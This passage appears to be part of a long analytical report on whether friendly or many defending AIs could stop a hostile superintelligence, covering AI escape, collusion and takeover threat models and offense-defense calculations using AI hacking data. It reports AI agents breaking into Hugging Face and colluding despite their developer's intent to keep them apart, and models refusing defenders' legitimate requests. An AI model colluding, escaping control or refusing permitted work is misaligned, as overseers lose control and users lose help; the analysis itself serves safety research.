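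Yudkowsky doubted that many independent superintelligences could coexist for long. He imagined each one founding a community with its own rules. Most would be good, and a few would be cruel but leave outsiders alone. Sooner or later one would be an aggressor, which he compared to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. It would consume everyone in the Solar System who wasn't already protected by an existing superintelligence.

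The card comparison makes a strong argument only if defense usually fails, as some invented figures show. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 5% chance of being an aggressor that nobody can stop. The chance that none of the first *n* is such an aggressor is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 14th and to about 8% at the 50th. But if existing defenders could stop 99 of every 100 aggressors, each new AI would add a risk of only 0.05%, and the chance of surviving the first 50 would be about 97.5%.

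Yudkowsky didn't claim to know whether offense or defense wins at the limits of technology. He wrote, "It could go either way." He wanted a guardian in either case, because a cruel ruler with perfect defenses could torture trillions of minds and nobody could get in to help them. He presented the idea of this guardian, the Sysop, as his personal opinion. If no single entity could be trusted with so much power, a friendly AI would have to favor independent civilizations instead.

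His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, comes closer to the four-step argument. It considers how many of the people building AI would have to get it right, which depends on what the AIs could do.

| What a hostile AI could do | What friendly AIs could do | Which AIs must be friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Serious damage, but not a global catastrophe by itself | Protect people, as long as they are the majority | Most of them |
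| Wipe out humanity, if it is first to pass a key threshold such as improving itself without help | Prevent or contain hostile AIs, if a friendly one passes the threshold first | The first |
| Wipe out humanity despite the efforts of friendly AIs | Neither protect people nor stop them from building more AIs | All of them |

Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump in intelligence, so he focused on the case where everything depends on the first AI to pass the threshold. He concluded, "The first AI must be Friendly." If no jump came, he thought people could switch to making most AIs friendly. He saw no hope if every AI had to be friendly, but he thought this unlikely.

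The claim that only a friendly superintelligence could stop a hostile one applies to just one case, where the first AI decides the outcome. If a friendly majority is enough, the defenders may be ordinary. If any hostile AI can destroy humanity despite its defenders, a friendly superintelligence would fail too.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once based its plan on this outlook. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, and described MIRI's mission as "just go do it". He has since abandoned that plan. His 2025 book with Nate Soares argues that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

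Two other writers who often appear in this history made somewhat different claims. Bostrom argues that a project with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to create a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and that the singleton could then prevent rivals from arising. A singleton could be a friendly AI, but also a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

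In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny". *Friendly artificial intelligence*, an archived Wikipedia article, says he believed that people did not yet know enough to create friendly AI. The nanny would be only slightly more intelligent than humans and would have surveillance powers. It would protect people from dangers such as nanotechnology and delay other AIs until someone had solved the safety problems. Because it would act early, it would only have to be stronger than the projects it was watching and would not need to match a mature superintelligence.

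### One guardian or many defenders

Yudkowsky's guardian would be built first and would prevent anyone from building an equal, so it would never have to fight one. Others expect hostile AIs to appear but to be outnumbered.

OpenAI's founders took this second view in 2015. In the interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, Elon Musk compared having many AIs with having few and said, "We think probably many is good." He particularly liked the idea of tying each AI to an individual person's will. The defending AIs would then only need to obey their owners, as long as most owners were decent. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a question-and-answer page on AI safety, cites a related suggestion by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that the "good guys" could counter misuse with more powerful defensive AIs.

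The two versions lead to nearly opposite policies. People who rely on a single guardian want one careful project to have a long lead, while those who rely on many defenders want strong AI to be spread widely.

In practice, many defensive AIs could become a single guardian. The question-and-answer page points out that if they coordinated, they might form what the researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan", with power that nobody could contest. They would have good reason to coordinate, since an enemy could otherwise attack them one at a time.

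### Could defenders copy the enemy's strategy?

Paul Christiano examined the case for many defenders in a 2019 post on what he called the "strategy-stealing assumption". The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in tic-tac-toe can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it.

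In Christiano's version, people with aligned AI and similar resources could do whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain influence over the future. They would gain about as much influence and could decide later how to use it.

For example, imagine 100 identical data centers, each running an equally capable AI. People control 99 of them, and a hostile AI controls the last. If the hostile AI's best plan is to earn money and build more data centers, people can do the same with theirs. Suppose both sides double their number of data centers every year. After ten years the hostile AI has not been defeated, but it has 1,024 data centers out of 102,400, which is still 1%.

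The example fails when one side can't usefully copy the other's strategy. Suppose the hostile AI releases a virus that kills people and leaves computers running. The other 99 AIs could make the same virus, but using it would only kill the people they were supposed to protect. Copying works for gathering resources, but not for attacks on things like clean air, food and hospitals, which people need and a hostile AI may not.

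Christiano suggested that in the worst case, aligned AIs might store people's minds digitally until the fighting was over. That might preserve humanity's influence over the distant future, but most people would not call it a successful defense.

The assumption also requires the defenders to keep up. An aligned AI would fall behind if it learned the enemy's strategy five years late or was too limited to carry it out. Christiano's argument therefore suggests that many aligned AIs could take the place of one friendly superintelligence, but it doesn't show that much weaker ones would be enough.

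### What if nobody can align the defender?

To build a friendly defender, people would first have to solve the problem that makes hostile AI likely. According to the question-and-answer page, LeCun's proposal would require people to make the defensive AI robustly good, which they don't yet know how to do. Supporters can reply that the argument only describes what a defense would require, so alignment research becomes more urgent.

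The reply is fair, but it doesn't account for the possibility that several AIs might fail together. If a company's training methods accidentally produce a misaligned AI, its other AIs may have the same fault, including any assigned to guard against misaligned ones. Competitors' AIs may have it too if they were trained with similar methods. The AIs meant to provide protection would in that case be least reliable when they were needed.

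This worry is much weaker if somebody made the AI hostile on purpose. If a cult gives its AI the goal of human extinction, that is no evidence about whether other people's AIs are aligned. Friendly AIs are therefore a more promising defense against the cult's AI than against an accidental paperclip maker, though writers who discuss "bad AIs" often treat the two alike.

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, thought OpenAI's founders had skipped over the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. His answer to what people should do if Dr. Evil used one was "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because he thought people had no right to expect that anyone would be able to control the first superintelligence.

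Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an aligned AI may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. They also argue that states will want AI that serves their own interests, and that states which don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. A friendly superintelligence that had to keep up with a hostile one for years could face the same pressure, and its owners might gradually remove its restraints.

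### What if the hostile AI comes first?

A single guardian AI is useful only if it is built before a hostile one. Alexander described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in its safety, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has an advantage because he skips the testing. If research is open, he can also take Dr. Good's unfinished design and switch it on.

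In 2001 Yudkowsky was more optimistic, predicting that even a hurried project would spend less than a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would not fall far behind. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that builders could evolve an AI instead of designing it. In that world, he thought, a project that cheated on safety would win, and humanity might survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred". Modern AI is closer to this exception, because companies use enormous amounts of computing power to adjust a model's numbers until it performs well, rather than designing its inner workings by hand.

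The importance of being first depends on how fast AI progresses. Alexander accepted that slow progress would probably produce many AIs of roughly equal ability, and that wide access would then make the most sense, but he expected faster progress. By his account, evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to early humans with spears, but people took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. *Why We Need Friendly AI* also argues that control could pass suddenly from humans to machines.

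He saw a dilemma for anyone who wanted many AIs as protection against one powerful user. A government would probably notice and stop a user who was becoming a quarter as powerful as itself. So the user could win only if their AI became strong enough to beat the army before the government reacted. But if AI can improve that fast, everybody else may not have time to get a comparable one.

The dilemma misses cases in between, such as a hostile AI that improves too fast for a legislature to respond but not too fast for other AI companies, which might respond within weeks. The events of 2026 look more like this than like a single AI leaping far ahead, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that could break into real companies. That could change if AI takes over AI research, because a lead of a few months might then matter far more.

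### Would scruples slow the defender down?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that defenders would be at a serious disadvantage against a hostile AI, even if they had powerful AIs under control. The hostile AI could break any law that got in its way, while careful owners would keep their AIs within the law, limit those AIs' access to the outside world and hesitate to approve drastic action. Rendall and colleagues cite Byrnes among the analysts who think AI may favor attackers over defenders.

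Waiting for human permission could make a defender dangerously slow. OpenAI's agents broke deep into Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. A defender that waited half an hour for approval at each important step could have taken at most 26 such steps in that time.

Owners can reduce the delay by approving some actions in advance, as banks do when they let software block suspicious card payments automatically. Advance approval would be harder for the actions that might matter most. To delete an escaped AI's copies, a defender might have to break into thousands of strangers' computers, including some in hospitals or hostile countries. A government could make that legal in an emergency, but it would then have an AI with permission to break into any computer, and people would have to trust both the AI and the officials who decided when the emergency was over.

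Honest defenders also have some advantages. They can buy chips openly, share information about an attack and ask the police for help. A hostile AI in hiding has to avoid notice, and any accomplice might report it. Defenders lose much of this advantage once the AI no longer needs to hide.

### Would the AIs fight each other at all?

The defenders might also make a deal with the hostile superintelligence. People and an AI could fail to agree because they can't judge each other's strength or trust each other's promises, but two superintelligences might be able to do both.

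Yudkowsky expects AIs to reach agreements that minimize conflict, according to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. In the ideal case, the AIs would avoid the losses of a war by reading each other's code and negotiating terms that gave each as much control over the future as it could expect from fighting. They would then adopt shared goals that reflected the agreement. If one AI had a 70% chance of winning a war and the other 30%, for example, the shared goals could give 70% of the weight to the first AI's goals.

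People would benefit from such a deal only if one of the parties cared about them. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, neither does. An American and a Chinese superintelligence, both misaligned, design a joint successor, which their governments welcome as a way to keep the peace. The successor later wipes out humanity. The scenario is fictional, but it shows why a superintelligence that isn't friendly may not protect people from a hostile one, even if the two are equals and rivals.

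One friendly AI could make a great difference. A forum post, *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs*, imagines negotiations among many AIs, all but one of which care nothing about humans. If the exception is truly friendly, it might bargain for a small share of the universe, which could still be more than people would ever need. An AI with a distorted idea of friendliness could be worse than an indifferent one, because it would object to people living freely and not just to the resources they used. The post's example is an AI that keeps people safe by sealing them in bunkers, lobotomized and on medical drips.

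The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent AIs from colluding. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion becomes harder as AIs differ more in their abilities, knowledge and situations, and as people give them opposing roles, such as auditor, competitor or "red team" (a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking). Adding more AIs can also make collusion harder. He considers these conditions easy to arrange and useful for other reasons.

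The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence on both sides. The agents cooperated even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. But they were hardly diverse, since most were copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and nobody had assigned any of them to catch the others. On Drexler's account, we should expect such agents to cooperate.

The remaining agents are harder to explain away, since they ran on a different model and used the same message board. That model also came from OpenAI, so the case can't show how AIs from rival companies would behave. Someone could test this by mixing models from several companies, making some of them auditors and rewarding them for reporting rule-breaking. Even a good result wouldn't settle whether AIs could fight a war without colluding. Drexler's strongest claim is about systems that answer questions, while AIs that fight a war have to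 act, share plans and keep secrets, which gives them more opportunities to collude.

### Who would control the guardian?

An AI that could defeat every rival AI could also defeat its owner's human opponents. A friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense would refuse an order to do so, but an AI aligned only with its owner would obey. Most proposals for many defenders rely on AIs of the second kind.

Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse to help, but AI could do their work. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power: leaders could replace staff with AIs loyal only to them, someone could build hidden loyalties into AIs that others trust, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

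The single-guardian plan is particularly vulnerable to the last of these. It needs one project to be far ahead, and the people who run that project could use the lead for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors recommend, among other measures, that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. These measures would help, but sharing access gives up some of the secrecy and speed that seem necessary in a race.

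A mistake in choosing a guardian's owner or its values might never be corrected, because the guardian would be a very strong source of stability. *AGI and lock in* argues that AI might make institutions extremely stable, which would be a disaster if those institutions served badly chosen and inflexible values. It also accepts that liberal democracy might need some stability to survive.

In a paper for the Foresight Institute, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look instead for ways to reduce existential risk without centralized "solutions". They begin with James Madison's remark that a government must first control the governed and then control itself. A guardian AI would be very good at controlling the governed, but nobody outside it would be strong enough to make it control itself.

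Alexander was less troubled by a bad owner. He wrote that he would prefer constitutional government to Google taking over the world, but that the loss would hardly compare with human extinction. That ranking is reasonable, but it's less useful as a guide to action, because an ambitious leader could always claim to be building a guardian, and nobody could easily check how close the hostile AI was.

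### Would people still be free?

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would lose their freedom even if the guardian worked, had no owner and cared about everyone. He begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow's point is that people would still be pets even if the AI treated them kindly.

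He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. One agent dominates another if it has:

- the capacity to interfere,
- on an arbitrary basis,
- in certain choices that the other could make.

Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful agent to take account of the other's interests. It doesn't matter whether the powerful agent wants to interfere, since a slave whose master happens never to give an order is still a slave. On this view, citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, if necessary, overthrow it.

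Sparrow accepts that a friendly AI could be a useful tool if it consulted people and did only what they wanted, but people would also have to be able to stop it if they disagreed. A superintelligence strong enough to protect people from all rivals would be strong enough to ignore their objections.

Sparrow also considers an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people. This doesn't satisfy him, because the AI could still harm them if it wanted to. It would have to be unable to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as a real agent. Fixing its motives forever would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might turn out to be wrong.

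Yudkowsky had expected people to dislike the idea of a Sysop, and answered that a being with unlimited power need not meddle. Most people might never notice it. That would reassure someone who thinks freedom means non-interference, but it doesn't answer Sparrow, who objects to the power itself. Rendall and colleagues cite a reply by Morgan Luck, who argues that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad.

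Sparrow objects that relying on a friendly superintelligence for defense would give people a master, even if the defense worked. If a hostile superintelligence already existed, most people would probably choose a kind master over death. But Sparrow is writing about an earlier choice, when people could still decide to build neither. He concludes that anyone who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

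### Does the defender have to be an equal?

The claim that only another superintelligence could resist a hostile one has the weakest support of the four steps. It follows if a superintelligence can defeat any weaker opponent, but early writing on friendly AI partly treated that as a safety assumption. In 2001 Yudkowsky called it "conservative" to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an AI. In a 2008 chapter, he explained that imagining an AI with absolute power helps expose bad designs, since a design that would hurt people in that case is wrong. This is sensible engineering, like designing a bridge for a heavier load than it will probably carry, but it isn't a prediction that a superintelligence would be unbeatable.

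Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect a superintelligence to be enormously powerful. In 2001 he wrote that an AI able to solve the protein folding problem could attain nanotechnology as quickly as laboratories could make the proteins it ordered. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, but this was not enough by itself to produce such nanotechnology. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, and a superintelligence might do much more with the same knowledge, though the need for physical experiments may slow even a very intelligent designer.

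"Weaker" is also too broad a term. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen will usually lose to a strong club player. Similarly, an AI that had just escaped might be more intelligent than any of its opponents but have a thousandth of their hardware, and a slightly less intelligent AI with all that hardware might contain it. Numerical models are needed to estimate how much hardware would make up for a given gap in intelligence. The 2008 chapter allows for this possibility, because it dismisses AIs of limited ability only if they can neither defeat unlimited ones nor prevent people from building them.

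Rendall and colleagues think that people's only chance to stop a superintelligence would be before it became one. They mean this as a warning, but it also implies that something weaker than a superintelligence could succeed if it acted early enough. Goertzel's nanny and a ban on building superintelligence both rely on that possibility.

Even a friendly superintelligence as capable as the hostile one might not be able to stop it. Yudkowsky points out in his chapter that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and that there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. Countries have relied on the threat of retaliation instead, which would work against a hostile AI only if people could threaten something it valued. If attacking is much easier than defending, a friendly superintelligence could match its enemy in every ability and still fail to keep people alive. If defending is easier,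 much weaker AIs or ordinary precautions might be enough. Having an equally intelligent defender would decide the outcome only between these extremes, and nobody has shown that a conflict with a superintelligence would fall there.

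## How large a lead would a defending AI need?

The lead a defending AI needs depends mainly on how much harder it is to stop an attack than to carry one out. Nobody can measure this for a superintelligence, but a few simple calculations show which quantities it depends on, and researchers have measured some of them for today's AI.

### What the offense-defense balance measures

Writers often give the offense-defense balance as a single ratio, such as 3 to 1 if a country must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. With real defenses, the ratio often changes as spending grows. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can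 walk around it, but spending twice as much closes the gap.

The balance between attack and defense also varies with the kind of attack, the attacker's aim and the two opponents. A defending AI might easily protect bank records but have great difficulty stopping an epidemic. Since the attacker chooses where to strike, the defender's lead must be large enough to protect whichever field is hardest to defend.

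### When there are many ways to attack

Suppose a hostile AI makes 100 attacks, any one of which would be a disaster if it succeeded, and the defender has a 99% chance of blocking each. If the attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of blocking all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the defender has a 99.9% chance of blocking each attack, the chance of blocking all 100 rises to about 90%.

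| Chance of blocking each attack | Chance of blocking all 10 | All 100 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a defender fails a tenth as often but faces ten times as many attacks, just as many attacks succeed, and AI may make the extra attacks cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of several models on a long simulated break-in. One attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. The cheaper model didn't get as far, but an attacker with a fixed budget could run it about 70 times as often.

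The calculation understates defenders' chances because it leaves out layered protection. If an attack has to get through three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, the defender stops 99.9% of attacks without any single barrier being that reliable.

A failed attack may also expose an AI in hiding. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the AI, after which people can shut it down. Its chance of succeeding before they catch it is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Without the risk of exposure, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 63%. Good detection can therefore make up for much of the barriers' weakness, at least until the AI no longer needs to hide.

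### When both sides search harder

Many attacks on software rely on "zero-days", flaws that the developer doesn't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a race to find them in which, as both sides put in more effort, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later.

To illustrate this, take a program with 100 flaws. Each side finds a share *x* of them, independently of the other, and the defender immediately fixes everything it finds. The attacker finds 100·*x* flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction 1 − *x* of those, so the number the attacker can use is

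100 · *x* · (1 − *x*).

This is 9 when *x* is 0.1, 25 when *x* is 0.5, and 9 when *x* is 0.9. The two sides rarely find the same flaws when neither searches much, but when both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

The same model shows how large a lead the defender needs. Suppose it wants to leave the attacker only one usable flaw on average.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if the defender finds as many | Flaws the defender must find to leave one usable | Defender's effort compared with the attacker's |
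|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 times |
| 50 | 25 | 98 | About 2 times |
| 90 | 9 | 99 | 1.1 times |

A small advantage is enough against a thorough attacker, provided the defender is even more thorough. But the model assumes that the last flaw takes no more work to find than the first. In practice, the last few are probably much harder to find, so the final ratio should be higher than 1.1. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern holds even with diminishing returns.

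The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they may find mostly the same flaws, which favors the defender. If they find exactly the same ones, a defender no more capable than the attacker can fix everything the attacker would have found, as long as it searches first.

Land wars can follow the same pattern. The Allies succeeded in Normandy partly because Germany had to spread its troops among many possible landing sites. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany might have defended every site well.

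Missile defense probably doesn't shift in the defender's favor as both sides grow. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, the ship takes one hit from 10 missiles and 100 hits from 1,000, so adding missiles and interceptors in equal numbers makes it less safe. To reverse this trend, the defender would have to fill every possible path with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way. If a conflict between AIs were more like missile defense, a defender that only kept pace would do worse as both sides grew.

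Some evidence suggests that software is moving toward the safer end. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with a weaker model led to 22 fixes. Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

That conclusion is premature, because a search that finds twelve times as many flaws as the last one doesn't show that few remain. Better evidence would be stronger and stronger models finding fewer and fewer flaws. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as anyone could find the old ones.

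### When flaws stay open after someone finds them

Finding a flaw doesn't help a defender until somebody fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws before attackers did. By late May the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026). By Anthropic's count, quoted on the computer security site Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers of open-source software and knew of 97 fixes, about 6%.

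The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. The project was less than two months old, which makes the low number of fixes less surprising. Anthropic notes that the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a new flaw, partly to give users time to update.

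Still, such delays can undo the benefit of a thorough search. In the model with 100 flaws, suppose each side finds 90 but the defender has fixed only 6% of those it found. The attacker can then use about 85 flaws, compared with 9 if the defender had fixed all 90.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models 18 recent fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. One of them, Mythos Preview, produced eight working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in about 12 hours, the first in less than an hour. Mozilla had made the fixes public a median of 19 days before releasing the version that contained them.

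The same model produced eight exploits for Windows at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service, one of the faster ways to update, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled devices. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attack involves more steps, such as choosing targets and avoiding detection. Their Firefox tests also targeted only the JavaScript engine, which is easier to attack than the whole browser.

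Open-weight models can now do similar work. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organization Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) studies the opposite case, "trailing-edge organizations" with old software, few security staff and little reason to change until someone attacks them. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

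Many of these organizations have been safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI can remove that protection by doing much of the attackers' work. Murphy and Stone also point out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies only to defenders who invest. If the defender in the model fixes nothing, the attacker can use every flaw it finds, and more searching never starts to favor the defense.

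Even a defending AI far ahead of its enemy could leave most of society exposed, because its fixes take time to be installed. If it wrote a perfect fix today and a hospital took two months to install it, the hospital's lead would be two months shorter than the AI's.

### When the defender has a head start

As a third illustration, suppose two AIs each double their resources (the computers, money and equipment they can use in the conflict) every four months, and the defender starts earlier. A four-month lead gives the defender twice its enemy's resources, and an eight-month lead gives it four times as much.

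If defense costs ten times as much as attack, the defender needs ten times the resources. The necessary lead is then

4 × log₂(10) ≈ 13 months.

| Cost of defense compared with attack | Lead if resources double every 4 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 5.7 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 19 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 38 months | 80 months |

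Slower growth makes the necessary lead longer, because each month of lead brings a smaller advantage. The middle column uses a doubling time of 5.7 months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled at that rate since 2024. Task length isn't the same as resources, so the column only shows how much the answer changes with the speed of progress.

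A defender could also make up for a shorter lead with more hardware. If it starts with eight times as many computers as its enemy, and defense takes ten times the resources of attack, it needs a lead of only about five or six weeks. That is encouraging if the hostile AI has just escaped and has few machines.

But the calculation treats computers and intelligence as interchangeable, which they may not be. Ten average chess players who vote on each move will probably still lose to a grandmaster. Nobody knows how many copies of a weaker AI could make up for a given gap in intelligence, or whether any number could.

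### How long are real leads?

The best-measured lead is that of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, over open-weight models. It is roughly how long defenders can use a new ability before anyone can run a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed model on each day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to have a strictly higher score. The British institute compared hacking ability in July and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

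| Who measured it | Ability | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show clearly whether the gap is closing, since the two organizations used different tests and Epoch AI's October figure is near the top of the British range. The true gap may also be longer than the general figure, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and companies don't always release their best models. But the British testers didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, which may have made the gap look longer than it is.

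In the head-start model, a lead of four to seven months gives the defender between 2 and 3.4 times its enemy's resources. That would be enough only if defense took no more than about three times the resources of attack. If defense took ten times the resources, even a seven-month lead would be only about half as long as the defender needed.

The lead over open-weight models matters most against criminals and governments that misuse those models. It might not matter against a hostile AI from a leading company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so outside defenders had no access to it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So a defender with a publicly available model expelled agents running on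 an unreleased one, although most of them had already stopped by then.

Companies have tried to lengthen the lead by giving defenders early access. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra, its new model, as the company's first at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking features. The testers include the American government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

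Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models had often refused defenders' requests. OpenAI responded in August by offering a more permissive model to defenders it had vetted.

Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. The company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough for a well-staffed software company to find and fix some flaws. But about two thirds of the British businesses in the survey had no policy of installing updates that quickly, so most of them might still have been exposed when the weights came out.

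Early access also can't last indefinitely. In April, OpenAI wrote that the most advanced hacking abilities were unlikely to remain with a few American companies for long. To make full use of a lead of several months, defenders would have to find flaws and also get the fixes onto other people's computers.

### Why a lead is worth less against a disease

Software has an advantage over most other targets because once somebody has written a fix, anyone can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. But some computers are harder to fix, including medical devices and factory controls that can only stop at fixed times.

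To protect people against a pathogen, researchers have to design a vaccine or drug and show that it is safe, factories have to make it, and health workers have to deliver it to people who may be afraid or hard to reach. A defending AI could design the vaccine or drug much faster than scientists do now, but it would speed up the other steps much less.

If cases of a disease doubled every five days and nothing slowed the spread, one case would become nearly 17 million in four months. A defending AI that designed a vaccine on the first day would still be too late for most of those people if factories needed six months to make it. The useful lead in this field is whatever people have prepared before the outbreak, such as stocks of protective equipment and spare factory capacity, which a more intelligent AI can't supply at the last minute.

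Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, so their result may not apply to them. More effort eventually favors the defender only if the defender can protect nearly every point of attack. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which shows that such protection is possible against one known disease, but it is much harder against an attacker who can keep designing new ones.

It is also hard to say how close the danger is. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't show that the models would give novices enough help to succeed.

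### Surprise and attacks nobody has thought of

All these calculations leave out the advantage of striking first. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately set it aside and consider only how much each side invests. In the head-start model, a surprise attack that disabled three quarters of the defender's computers would erase two doublings, or eight months, of its lead. A defender that started 13 months ahead would have about five left.

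The model's steady growth is also unrealistic, because AI sometimes improves suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If a hostile AI made a jump like that, a defender with a four-month lead would fall three months behind.

History gives some reason to think that attack and defense tend to keep up with each other. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technology seldom shifts the balance. Death rates from conflict show no clear long-run trend. But *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that these deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons made attack far easier than defense, for example, but the threat of retaliation has helped keep countries from using them.

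The most important omission from the calculation with 100 attacks is any attack the defender has never considered. The calculation assumes the defender has at least some protection against each attack. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the hostile AI has found one the defender can't stop. If the defender has a 99.9% chance of blocking each known attack, its overall chance of stopping every attack falls from 90% to 81%. Improving the 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the overall chance only to 89%, and perfect protection against every known attack would leave it at 90%.

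Mozilla has seen no flaw found by AI that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It doubts that future models will discover forms of software attack beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it. Nobody designed the human body or the world economy that way, so Mozilla's optimism is harder to justify there. A defending AI could use part of its lead to look for unknown attacks, but it would have no way to tell when it had found them all.

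## Could hardening, narrow tools or prevention do the job instead?

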